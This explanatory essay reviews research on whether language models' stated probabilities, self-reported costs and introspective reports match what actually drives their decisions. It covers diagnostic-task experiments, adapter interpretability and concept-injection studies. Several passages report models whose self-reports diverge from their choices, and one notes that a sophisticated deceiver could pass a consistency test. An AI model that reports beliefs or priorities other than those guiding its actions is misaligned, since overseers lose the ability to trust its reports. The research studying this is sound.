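An experiment with real prizes that the model can verify could distinguish the three explanations. For example, the prize could be the right to choose the next task, and the model could see in earlier rounds that winners did get to choose. The researchers would first fit the model's utilities for those tasks, then measure how well it writes and how often it retries a failing step when a preferred task is at stake.

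| Explanation | Writing for a preferred prize | Retries for a preferred prize |
|---|---|---|
| The utilities describe only answers to choice questions | No better | No more |
| The model didn't believe in the original prizes | Better | More |
| Preferences affect decisions but not quality | No better | More |

The researchers should also give the same models the original promises about saving lives. If writing improves for the real prizes but not for the promised ones, the models probably didn't believe the promises. If it improves for neither, the retries show whether the preferences affect any behaviour beyond the choice questions.

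Even if a model retries more often for outcomes it prefers, something else could cause both, such as caution about controversial recipients. Researchers could rule this out by training random preferences into a model, as Plunkett and colleagues did for Macbeth's choices between condos. If they then reversed one of those preferences and the model persisted longer for the outcome it used to avoid, the preference itself would be the most likely cause.

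## Whether stated probabilities match the beliefs behind decisions

Many decisions, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill, depend on a probability as well as on utilities. Because choices alone don't separate beliefs from utilities, a modeller usually asks the agent for the probability, treats the answer as the agent's belief and then fits the utilities. If the agent used a different probability to decide, the fitted utilities will be wrong.

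Suppose a language model says that a patient has a 30% chance of a disease and recommends treatment. Let *c<sub>FN</sub>* be the cost of missing a case (a false negative) and *c<sub>FP</sub>* the cost of an unnecessary treatment (a false positive). If the probability of disease is *p*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c<sub>FP</sub>* and not treating has an expected cost of *p c<sub>FN</sub>*. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore treats when

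$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At the stated 30%, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.3, so the modeller concludes that the model counts a missed case as more than 2.33 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the belief behind the decision was 60%, the ratio need only exceed 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the model might count an unnecessary treatment as worse than a missed case. A hospital that relied on the 30% figure and wanted fewer unnecessary treatments might try to change the model's priorities when the problem was its estimate of the risk.

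Observing more choices doesn't help if the gap between stated probabilities and the beliefs behind decisions is systematic. The odds of disease, *p*/(1 − *p*), are 3.5 times as high at 60% as at 30%. Suppose a model always divides the odds it decides by by 3.5 before stating them, and gives equal weight to missing a case and treating a healthy patient. It treats when its belief is above 50%, which corresponds to a stated probability above about 22%. A modeller who takes the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs would infer that it considers a missed case 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and would still predict every decision correctly.

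### A test that doesn't require the utilities

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check stated probabilities without knowing what the agent wants. If the stated probability is the belief behind the action, then among cases with the same stated probability, the action should carry no further information about the truth (conditional independence).

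For example, suppose a model gives each of 700 patients a 30% chance of disease, but treats only some of them.

| Model's decision | Ill | Well | Total | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 150 | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| Don't treat | 60 | 340 | 400 | 15% |
| All patients | 210 | 490 | 700 | 30% |

The stated probability of 30% is calibrated, since 30% of the patients are ill. But the model treats 71% of the ill patients and only 31% of the well ones. It can't see who is ill, so its decisions must respond to something in the patients' descriptions that the stated probability doesn't reflect.

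The omission also affects the fitted costs. If the model actually believed the risk was 50% for the patients it treated and 15% for the others, its decisions fit any cost ratio between 1 and 5.67. A modeller who uses 30% for every patient sees the model treat some and not others at the same apparent risk, and would naturally conclude that it is nearly indifferent at 30%, with a cost ratio of about 2.33.

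The test applies to a broad class of near-rational agents. Let *x* be the description of a case, *θ* the truth (ill or well), *P<sub>S</sub>* the agent's belief and *u*(*a*, *θ*) its utility from action *a*. The agent's probabilities of taking each action, *q*(*x*), are the values of *λ* that maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P_S(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) \;-\; C(\lambda).$$

The first part is expected utility. The second, *C*, is a penalty that allows for randomness or a habit of sticking to a default policy. One choice of *C* gives the logit model. The definition includes two important assumptions:

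- Utility depends only on the action and the truth, and not on other details of the case.
- Any randomness in the choice is unrelated to the truth.

The proof follows quickly. If the agent has the same belief *B* about two patients, every action has the same expected utility for both, so the agent is equally likely to treat either of them. This remains true if one patient is ill and the other is well. Averaging over all the patients with belief *B* gives

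$$\Pr(a \mid B, \text{ill}) = \Pr(a \mid B, \text{well}) = q_a(B).$$

If the stated probability is *B*, then among patients with the same stated probability, the action can't distinguish those who are ill from those who are well. If it does, no agent of this kind could hold the stated probability as its belief, whatever its utilities. This result holds even if the belief is inaccurate. It also covers agents that weight probabilities in the distorted way described by prospect theory, a psychological account of choices under risk.

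### What failing and passing mean

The test's result depends heavily on the assumption about utility. Suppose a model accurately reports its belief that each patient in a group has a 30% risk of illness, but it underestimates how much age raises that risk. It also treats older patients more readily because it thinks a missed case would harm them more. At the same stated risk, older patients are then ill more often and treated more often, so the model fails the test even though it reported its belief correctly. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can't distinguish such a preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as part of the belief. If they let utility depend on every detail of a case, any behaviour could be explained as the agent's preference, and the test would rule out nothing.

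A model can also fail because its reports are noisy. If it bases its decisions on a belief of 45% for one patient and 20% for another but happens to state 30% for both, its actions will carry information that its stated probabilities don't. According to Yamin and colleagues, a rational agent that fails must "know more than they say", but it may only be stating its beliefs imprecisely.

Passing is also weak evidence, because an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random passes, since its actions carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that higher stated probabilities must shift choices towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient is ill. They prove that an agent meeting both conditions behaves exactly like some near-rational agent that believes what it states. They compare passing to failing to falsify a report, and point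 out that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

The model that always states odds 3.5 times too low would also pass the test. Each of its statements corresponds to exactly one belief, so holding the statement fixed also holds the belief fixed. The test can detect when one stated probability covers several beliefs, but not a consistent shift, the error that led the modeller to the wrong cost ratio.

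### Results on medical diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They gave each model 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times. The model stated its probability for the condition in one context and, in a separate one, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

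In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test showed that the action carried information beyond the stated probability. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't change this. To measure the size of the effect, the researchers trained one program to predict the truth from the stated probability alone and another from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error, averaged over the four tasks. In the example of 700 patients, knowing the action would reduce the error from 0.21 to 0.18, or by 14%.

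| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. This comparison is the better guide to how much the omission matters, because it measures predictions for patients that the program hadn't seen in training. But a small improvement isn't always reassuring, because some of these models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks, and in those cases their actions show almost nothing about their beliefs.

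In nine combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, they were consistent with a flat or rising pattern, and Llama's choices on fever violated the condition. Repeated reports for the same patient had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so noise could explain some of the failures of independence.

### The stated probability as a measurement

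Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions under stated costs. They then fitted a single number per case, the latent belief, to predict the outputs.

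Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a latent belief inferred from all the other available outputs. For weak models it achieved much less. In capable models, actions also typically added little information about the truth. These results are more encouraging than those for GPT-5 and Llama 4, and they include a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra. However, Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the latent belief, so a consistent shift in the stated probabilities would also shift the latent belief.

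Their experiment suggests that some mismatches may arise because a model's belief differs between the context where it states a probability and the one where it decides, even if it reports its belief honestly. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions and probabilities generally predicted each other better when both came after the same reasoning.

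Some models contradict themselves even when they give a probability and a decision in the same answer. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) told six small models the cost of each kind of error, so that only one action was consistent with each stated probability. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for the three most coherent models. The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt included the costs, although the evidence was the same.

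Fine-tuning the models to keep their original probability and choose the matching action reduced both problems. But this training may have made the stated probability guide the decision, so the result does not show what guided the decision before training.

Models also struggle to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer a question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that models mostly failed to abstain when they should have, even though their stated confidence was informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence aligns better with whether a model commits to an answer than with whether the answer is right. A close match between confidence and action therefore does not show that the stated figure is a good estimate of how likely the answer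 is to be right.

### Fitting the costs of diagnostic errors

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues used stated probabilities to estimate models' preferences. They gave the same four models the same four diagnostic tasks and again asked for probabilities and decisions separately. As in the treatment example, false positives and false negatives each incur a loss, and deferring incurs a fixed loss. They then fitted a logit model to find the ratios between these losses that best explain the decisions.

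They also asked each model for the costs, in general and for individual patients. All the models reported a higher cost for missed cases, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and each set of costs.

| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Fitted costs |
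|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. For Llama, the fitted costs still did hardly better than its reports for individual patients. The researchers also asked what the relative costs *should* be, not what costs the model was using. A doctor might sincerely say that missing heart disease should count for ten times as much as a false alarm, while knowing that she doesn't practise that way. The mismatch therefore shows that the answers are a poor guide to the models' decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the models don't know their own priorities.

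Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the fitted ratios towards the requested ones, but they often fell short or went too far. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek did worst.

The researchers then predicted how much these instructions would improve decisions, as measured by the requested costs. Predictions that assumed the models fully adopted those costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement, while predictions that used the costs fitted after the instructions had a correlation of 0.91. The higher correlation supports the cost model as a description of how behaviour changed, but the second set of predictions had a large advantage because its costs were fitted to the same decisions it was predicting.

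Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the fitted costs. Models deferred less, so the fitted cost of deferring rose, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate. With that estimate in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning made decisions that matched its newly fitted costs 100% of the time. If the model had already been using this number, repeating it should have changed little. But the model was told only that the probability "has been estimated", so it may have treated the number as independent evidence and become more confident about deciding.

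### How much depends on the stated probabilities

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities would change their results. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% of their value changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%. Using the average of five reports changed it by less than 2%. The ratios were also broadly similar when the prompt asking for the probability stated the costs, though less so for Llama.

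These checks show that the results don't depend heavily on random error or on one wording of the question. But they don't rule out a consistent gap between the probability a model states and the one it uses to make decisions, because if five reports are all too low, their average will be too low as well.

A gap between the probabilities a model states and those it acts on would affect some findings more than others. In the treatment example, if the stated odds differ from the odds behind the decisions by a constant factor, the fitted ratio will be off by the same factor before and after the model receives new instructions. The modeller could still tell whether the ratio rose or fell, but could be wrong about whether it reached the target. The finding that models exaggerate how much weight they give to missed cases could also be wrong. If a model states higher odds of disease than it uses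 to decide, the fitted ratio will be too low, and an accurate self-report will look exaggerated.

Setting known penalties for errors can help detect a consistent gap between a model's stated probabilities and the beliefs behind its decisions. If the penalty for a missed case is four times that for a false alarm, the model should switch from ruling out the disease to diagnosing it at a probability of 20%. Smolin and Wilder compared models' switching points with several such thresholds, describing the same decision as a probability threshold, a pair of penalties or a bet. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the description, and often required a higher probability before betting. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the requested thresholds, and the description had little effect on its decisions.

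A model that switches at the wrong point may be misreporting its belief or ignoring the costs. An error in applying the costs could also cancel out a consistent misreport and hide it, but this is unlikely to happen across several thresholds and descriptions. The strongest model's stated probabilities are therefore probably close to the beliefs behind its decisions, at least when the prompt specifies the costs.

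## Evidence from inside language models

An agent's report about itself can match its behaviour even if the report comes from a separately stored fact rather than from what drives the behaviour. With a language model, researchers can test for this by switching off parts of the model and checking whether its choices and reports change together. If both depend on the same parts, they probably share a cause, in which case the report is grounded as well as accurate.

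A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer receives a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and adjusts them. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. Atkinson and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on characters with random tastes, but kept the model's original weights fixed and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to each layer. Whatever the model learned about the characters' tastes is therefore in the adapter, where the researchers can look for it.

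### Learning to choose before learning to report

The model could choose for the characters well before it could describe their tastes. In a copy saved early in training, the correlation between the target weights and the weights fitted to its choices was 0.82, but faithfulness, the correlation between fitted and reported weights, was only 0.25. In a copy saved after three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The training examples contained only choices, so the model was not trained on accurate reports.

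The early copy seems to have had a transparent preference, which shaped its choices but hardly affected what it said. This was true only when it had to answer at once. When the model could reason in writing first, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training. It may have tried out some choices in its written reasoning and inferred the weights from them, as an observer would.

Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose, but the ones with 4 and 8 billion weights had negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to be the opposite of how they chose. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

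### Removing and freezing layers

To find where the adapter stored the tastes, the researchers switched it off in all the layers below a certain point, then in all the layers above it, and repeated this for different points in the stack. Each time, they checked how well the choices and reports still followed the target weights. The effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the late copy than in the early copy, so the information about tastes had apparently moved towards the start of the stack.

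Atkinson and colleagues suggest why the location might matter. Before any fine-tuning, a model already has mechanisms for putting what it knows into words. Information that enters in layers after those mechanisms can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", but it arrives too late for the model to describe it.

If so, forcing the model to store the tastes early should improve its reports. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and couldn't report faithfully when the adapter covered all of them. They attached the adapter to only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and left the rest unchanged. The model still chose well, and its reports became much more faithful. When they attached the adapter only to later layers, faithfulness was about zero or negative, so the adapter's smaller size doesn't explain the improvement. These results also suggest that the early copy's reports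 were poor because it lacked access to the tastes rather than because it was unwilling to report them, a distinction that is hard to draw from behaviour alone.

The researchers found the same early storage in a faithful adapter for another model, Gemma 4 31B. But Gemma's reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, so the long delay may be specific to Qwen3.

### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

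Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could pick out the faithful models without reading any reports. They used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each component of the adapter contributes to an answer. They turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step they calculated how far a small change in each component would move the answer towards the one the full adapter gives. Adding up the steps gives every component a score. They scored the components once for choosing and once for reporting, and compared the two lists using

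$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is component *i*'s score for choosing and *b<sub>i</sub>* is its score for reporting. Suppose an adapter has three components, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting are 2, 2 and 0, the similarity is 0.89. If they are 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.10.

For the test, the researchers trained two very small adapters for each new character on the same data, one on top of the early copy and one on top of the late copy. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late copy reported faithfully. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups. It also mattered most for choosing in the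 faithful models, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing in the unfaithful ones.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also tested the sharing directly. They ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

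This is good evidence that choices and reports shared a cause in the faithful models, at least on average, but it is a much weaker test of any one model. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the others. If both groups' scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues accept that one can conclude little from a low score, since a model may report accurately by a separate route.

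The comparison is also confounded, because every faithful model was built on the late copy and every unfaithful one on the early copy. Some of the difference could therefore come from the extra training rather than faithfulness. A further analysis avoids this by comparing 100 characters within the early copy, which described some of them much better than others. Characters with more faithful reports tended to have higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

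Even if a model's choices and reports rely on shared parts, the model may not observe itself choosing. Suppose the adapter stores "Macbeth likes low ceilings" once, and the model uses it both to choose a condo and to answer a question about Macbeth. The report is grounded, because changing the stored taste would change both the choice and the answer. They are therefore not separate effects of the same training, but this doesn't show whether the model represents the taste as its own.

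The setting is also very simple, with five attributes and additive preferences. The researchers studied adapters instead of fully retrained models, and compared components only in Qwen3-32B. Frontier models, whose preferences nobody chose, may store them quite differently.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models more directly, by changing their activations and asking whether they detected the change. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked what it detected.

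A trial counted as a success if the model said it noticed an injected thought before the concept appeared in its answer, and then named the concept correctly. If the concept had appeared first, the model could have inferred it by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals raised many more false alarms.

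Most trials failed. At low strengths the models usually noticed nothing, and at high strengths they rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarizes later research that did find such a shift in other models, and adds that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make the same distinction in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). As Singh and colleagues describe their findings, models detect that something is odd but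 often guess a common word when asked what it is.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain a choice. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to say it was intended if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word. People in the choice-blindness experiments often defended photographs they hadn't picked, whereas Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. The injection also shows, however, that an experimenter can make a model falsely claim an intention.

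### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues agree that detecting an injection requires privileged access, because the text contains no sign of it. They argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires *second-order computation*, meaning that the model must represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the right cause, but nobody would say it represented its own state.

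Lindsey compared injected trials only with normal ones, so "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a condition without injection, in which the prompt made the model's state unusual by telling it, in about twenty different ways, that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up. In the two-answer version, the model could report an injection or no injection. In the three-answer version, it could also say that the prompt had manipulated it.

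The table shows how often some of the models reported an injection.

| Model and answers allowed | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Prompt about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, two answers | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two answers | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three answers | 17.2% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three answers | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

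Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the prompt as after a real injection. That isn't an unreasonable answer when the only alternative is that nothing happened, so the version with three answers is the fairer test. Llama 3.1 8B failed it completely. Llama 3.1 70B did better under one wording, reporting an injection more than twice as often when there was one. But it attributed 37.6% of real injections to the prompt, almost as many as it identified correctly, and under the other wording it performed near chance. Its partial success could also mean that the prompts disturbed it less, because it answered that nothing had happened in 55% of the trials with a prompt.

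Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may be better at distinguishing an injected concept from an insistent prompt. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the models read an unrelated sentence, and they could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly. This shows that the models can keep injected content and text somewhat separate, but it doesn't test whether they would mistake an insistent prompt for an injection.

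A model could clearly fail the three-answer test and still be able to introspect. As Singh and colleagues point out, a system could represent its own state accurately without knowing what caused it, much as people can know they are anxious without knowing why. A model could also pass without introspecting, by learning to recognise the typical traces of each kind of interference.

### How models locate a change

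Later experiments studied what happens between an injection and the report. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked three open models to name the place or answer "none". The models named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures overstate the models' general accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

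Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. "Gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads in a later layer affect which place it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. An early copy of Qwen3 that chooses by Macbeth's tastes but can't describe them may have a similar problem, in which the information is present in the model but doesn't reach its report.

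The task may be easier than it looks, though. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a very simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Early in training it was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. After training, the model itself answered correctly in 89.6% of trials. A disturbance evidently leaves traces throughout a network, and a model can learn to use them without any general ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues say they don't know whether the model relies on the same traces as their classifier.

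### Comparing the model with an outsider

A model's report could also depend on its internal state yet contain only what an outsider could find out as easily. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this includes too much. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

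One study tested whether language models can report their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then reported whether their temperature was high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no more accurate about themselves than other models that saw only the request and the sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

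This is a clear failure, but it may not be surprising. Temperature takes effect after the model has calculated its scores for the candidate words, so the model may have no internal trace of it to report before it starts writing. A model is better placed to report its preferences, because they affect the calculation itself.

An earlier paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), tested whether models consult their own internal probabilities when asked about grammar. The researchers asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. If a model consults its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers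 found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were.

But "is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, so a model can answer it from what it knows about English, much as in Evans's example of the world war. The result shows that the answers didn't draw on privileged access to the probabilities. It is weaker evidence about what the model would say if asked about the probabilities themselves.

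The computation standard excludes most of the results on preferences. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports, each a list of five numbers, to get a character's reported weights. They fitted the weights that drive its choices from only 16 decisions, each a single token. An outsider who can question the model and see its answer probabilities can therefore learn its preferences with less computation by watching it choose. The faithful reports are grounded, but they probably aren't introspection under this definition.

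### Which definitions the critique affects

Much of the disagreement comes from the different standards that researchers set.

| Definition | What a report must have | Effect of the prompt control |
|---|---|---|
| *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* | Accuracy and a causal link to the state | None |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Faithfulness and grounding | None |
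| Song and colleagues | Better reliability than an outsider can get at the same cost | None |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, no reliance on the model's own output, and some internal recognition of the state | Casts doubt on what the model recognises |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a representation of the model's own states | Removes injection detection as sufficient evidence |

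Singh and colleagues aim their critique at theories in which introspection is an inner sense, or a thought about one's own thoughts. They say that an inferential account, in which we learn about ourselves much as we learn about others, is easier to satisfy. They don't claim that Lindsey meant introspection in the strong sense, only that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites that reading. Zou and colleagues, who largely agree with them about what the models did, reply that detecting an unusual internal state *is* a form of introspection by Lindsey's criteria, as long as the model doesn't just translate the change directly into an answer.

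Another part of the critique applies even to weaker definitions. In some experiments, researchers label sentences according to a model's activations and ask the model to predict the labels from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well from the input words alone, before the model had processed them in context. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. Success on the original task therefore doesn't establish privileged access, let alone second-order computation. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this flaw by using random weights.

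Singh and colleagues suggest that evidence of second-order computation would be stronger if the internal signal responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, if the model used it for something besides the report, such as hedging an uncertain answer, and if researchers could separate it from whatever usually accompanies it. Reversing a stored taste and checking that the model's choices and reports both change to match would test only grounding. To test for second-order computation, researchers would also have to find a signal that represents the taste as something the model is acting on, and show that the report depends on that signal.

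## Drawing conclusions when choices and self-reports disagree

Most modellers can't switch off parts of the agent they are studying, so they have only a record of choices and a self-report that contradicts it. What they should conclude depends on whether they want to predict the agent, explain its behaviour or serve its interests. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of them planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

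The best way to predict these employees' savings is to use their past contributions and ignore their plans. Explaining their behaviour requires both. They would have no reason to plan to save more if they didn't care about retirement income, but they have saved less than they would if they cared a lot and acted on it. A model in which they keep putting off the change while expecting to make it soon fits both the plans and the inaction. An employer who wants to serve their interests has good reason to give the self-reports more weight than the contributions, though some employees may say they should save more only because it sounds responsible.

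Self-reports are sometimes a better guide to behaviour than past choices. Suppose a tenant who has always taken noisy flats starts working nights and says she will now need a quiet bedroom. The modeller could not have learned this from her earlier choices.

### When choices mislead about interests

Beshears and colleagues identify five conditions that make people's choices a poor guide to their interests:

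- People accept a default without actively choosing. At four firms, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, and between 86% and 96% if the firm enrolled them automatically.
- The options are complex. For every ten funds added to a plan's menu, the share of employees who join is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.
- People have little experience of the consequences. They learn about late fees by paying them, but a middle-aged worker has never lived through a retirement.
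- Someone is marketing one of the options. Some funds that track the same share index charge ten times as much as others, and people pay the higher fees partly because of advertising.
- The costs and benefits come at different times.

A person's choice can depend on when she makes it. Suppose an investment requires giving up 4 units of utility and returns 6 units one period later, and the investor counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. If she decides in advance, both amounts are halved and the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so she would commit to it. When the time comes, the loss counts in full and the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she refuses. Her choices reveal two opposite preferences but don't show which is in her interest.

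To work out people's interests in such cases, Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. A modeller can fit a model that includes the suspected biases and then remove those biases, on stated assumptions about which motives should count. Firms can make employees choose without a default, which produced enrolment rates between those seen when employees were enrolled by default and when they were not. Experienced people's choices deserve more weight, since new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones. The choices of people with real training and the advice of experts who have nothing to sell also deserve more weight. Averaging over many people helps if their errors cancel out. Finally, the modeller can ask people what they want.

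Economists have traditionally dismissed self-reports because saying something commits people to nothing. Beshears and colleagues reply that people also make some choices to impress others, and that a good model should explain both what people do and what they say. They cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year and then started again. Those attempts are behaviour, so a model that treats smoking as simply what smokers want has to explain them even if it ignores self-reports.

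Self-reports can also help a modeller decide which choices to trust. People who chose low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose high-fee ones. The modeller should ask how confident people are in the particular choice, because Morris and colleagues found that people's general opinion of their self-insight didn't predict how accurately they reported the weights behind their choices.

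Beshears and colleagues think a government should advise people only when these measures tend to agree, and should leave people free to ignore the advice. When the measures conflict, they think it should not intervene. That is sensible for governments, but a doctor with an unconscious patient has to decide what to do, even if the patient's earlier answers contradict each other.

### Working back through a mistake

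People's choices can reveal what they want even when a mistake stops them from getting it. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. The next flip will decide which fruit she receives, and she prefers to get blueberries if it lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads. After six tails she has the opposite preference, and if she has seen no flips she is indifferent.

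Let *B* and *H* be her utilities for blueberries and huckleberries, and *p* her probability of tails. After six heads, the arrangement she prefers is better than the alternative by

$$[pB + (1-p)H] - [pH + (1-p)B] = (2p-1)(B-H).$$

A modeller who assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct sets *p* at 0.5. The difference is then zero whatever *B* and *H* are, so she shouldn't care which arrangement she gets. To explain why she does, the modeller has to suppose that the value of fruit depends on the coin, so that blueberries have a bigger advantage over huckleberries when it lands tails. That advantage could be 3 units for tails and 1 for heads, if she always prefers blueberries, or −1 for tails and −3 for heads, if she always prefers huckleberries. Both fit her choice, so the modeller can't tell from it which fruit she prefers.

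If the modeller knows that she gives tails a 55% chance, the difference is 0.1(*B* − *H*). She prefers the first arrangement, so she likes blueberries more.

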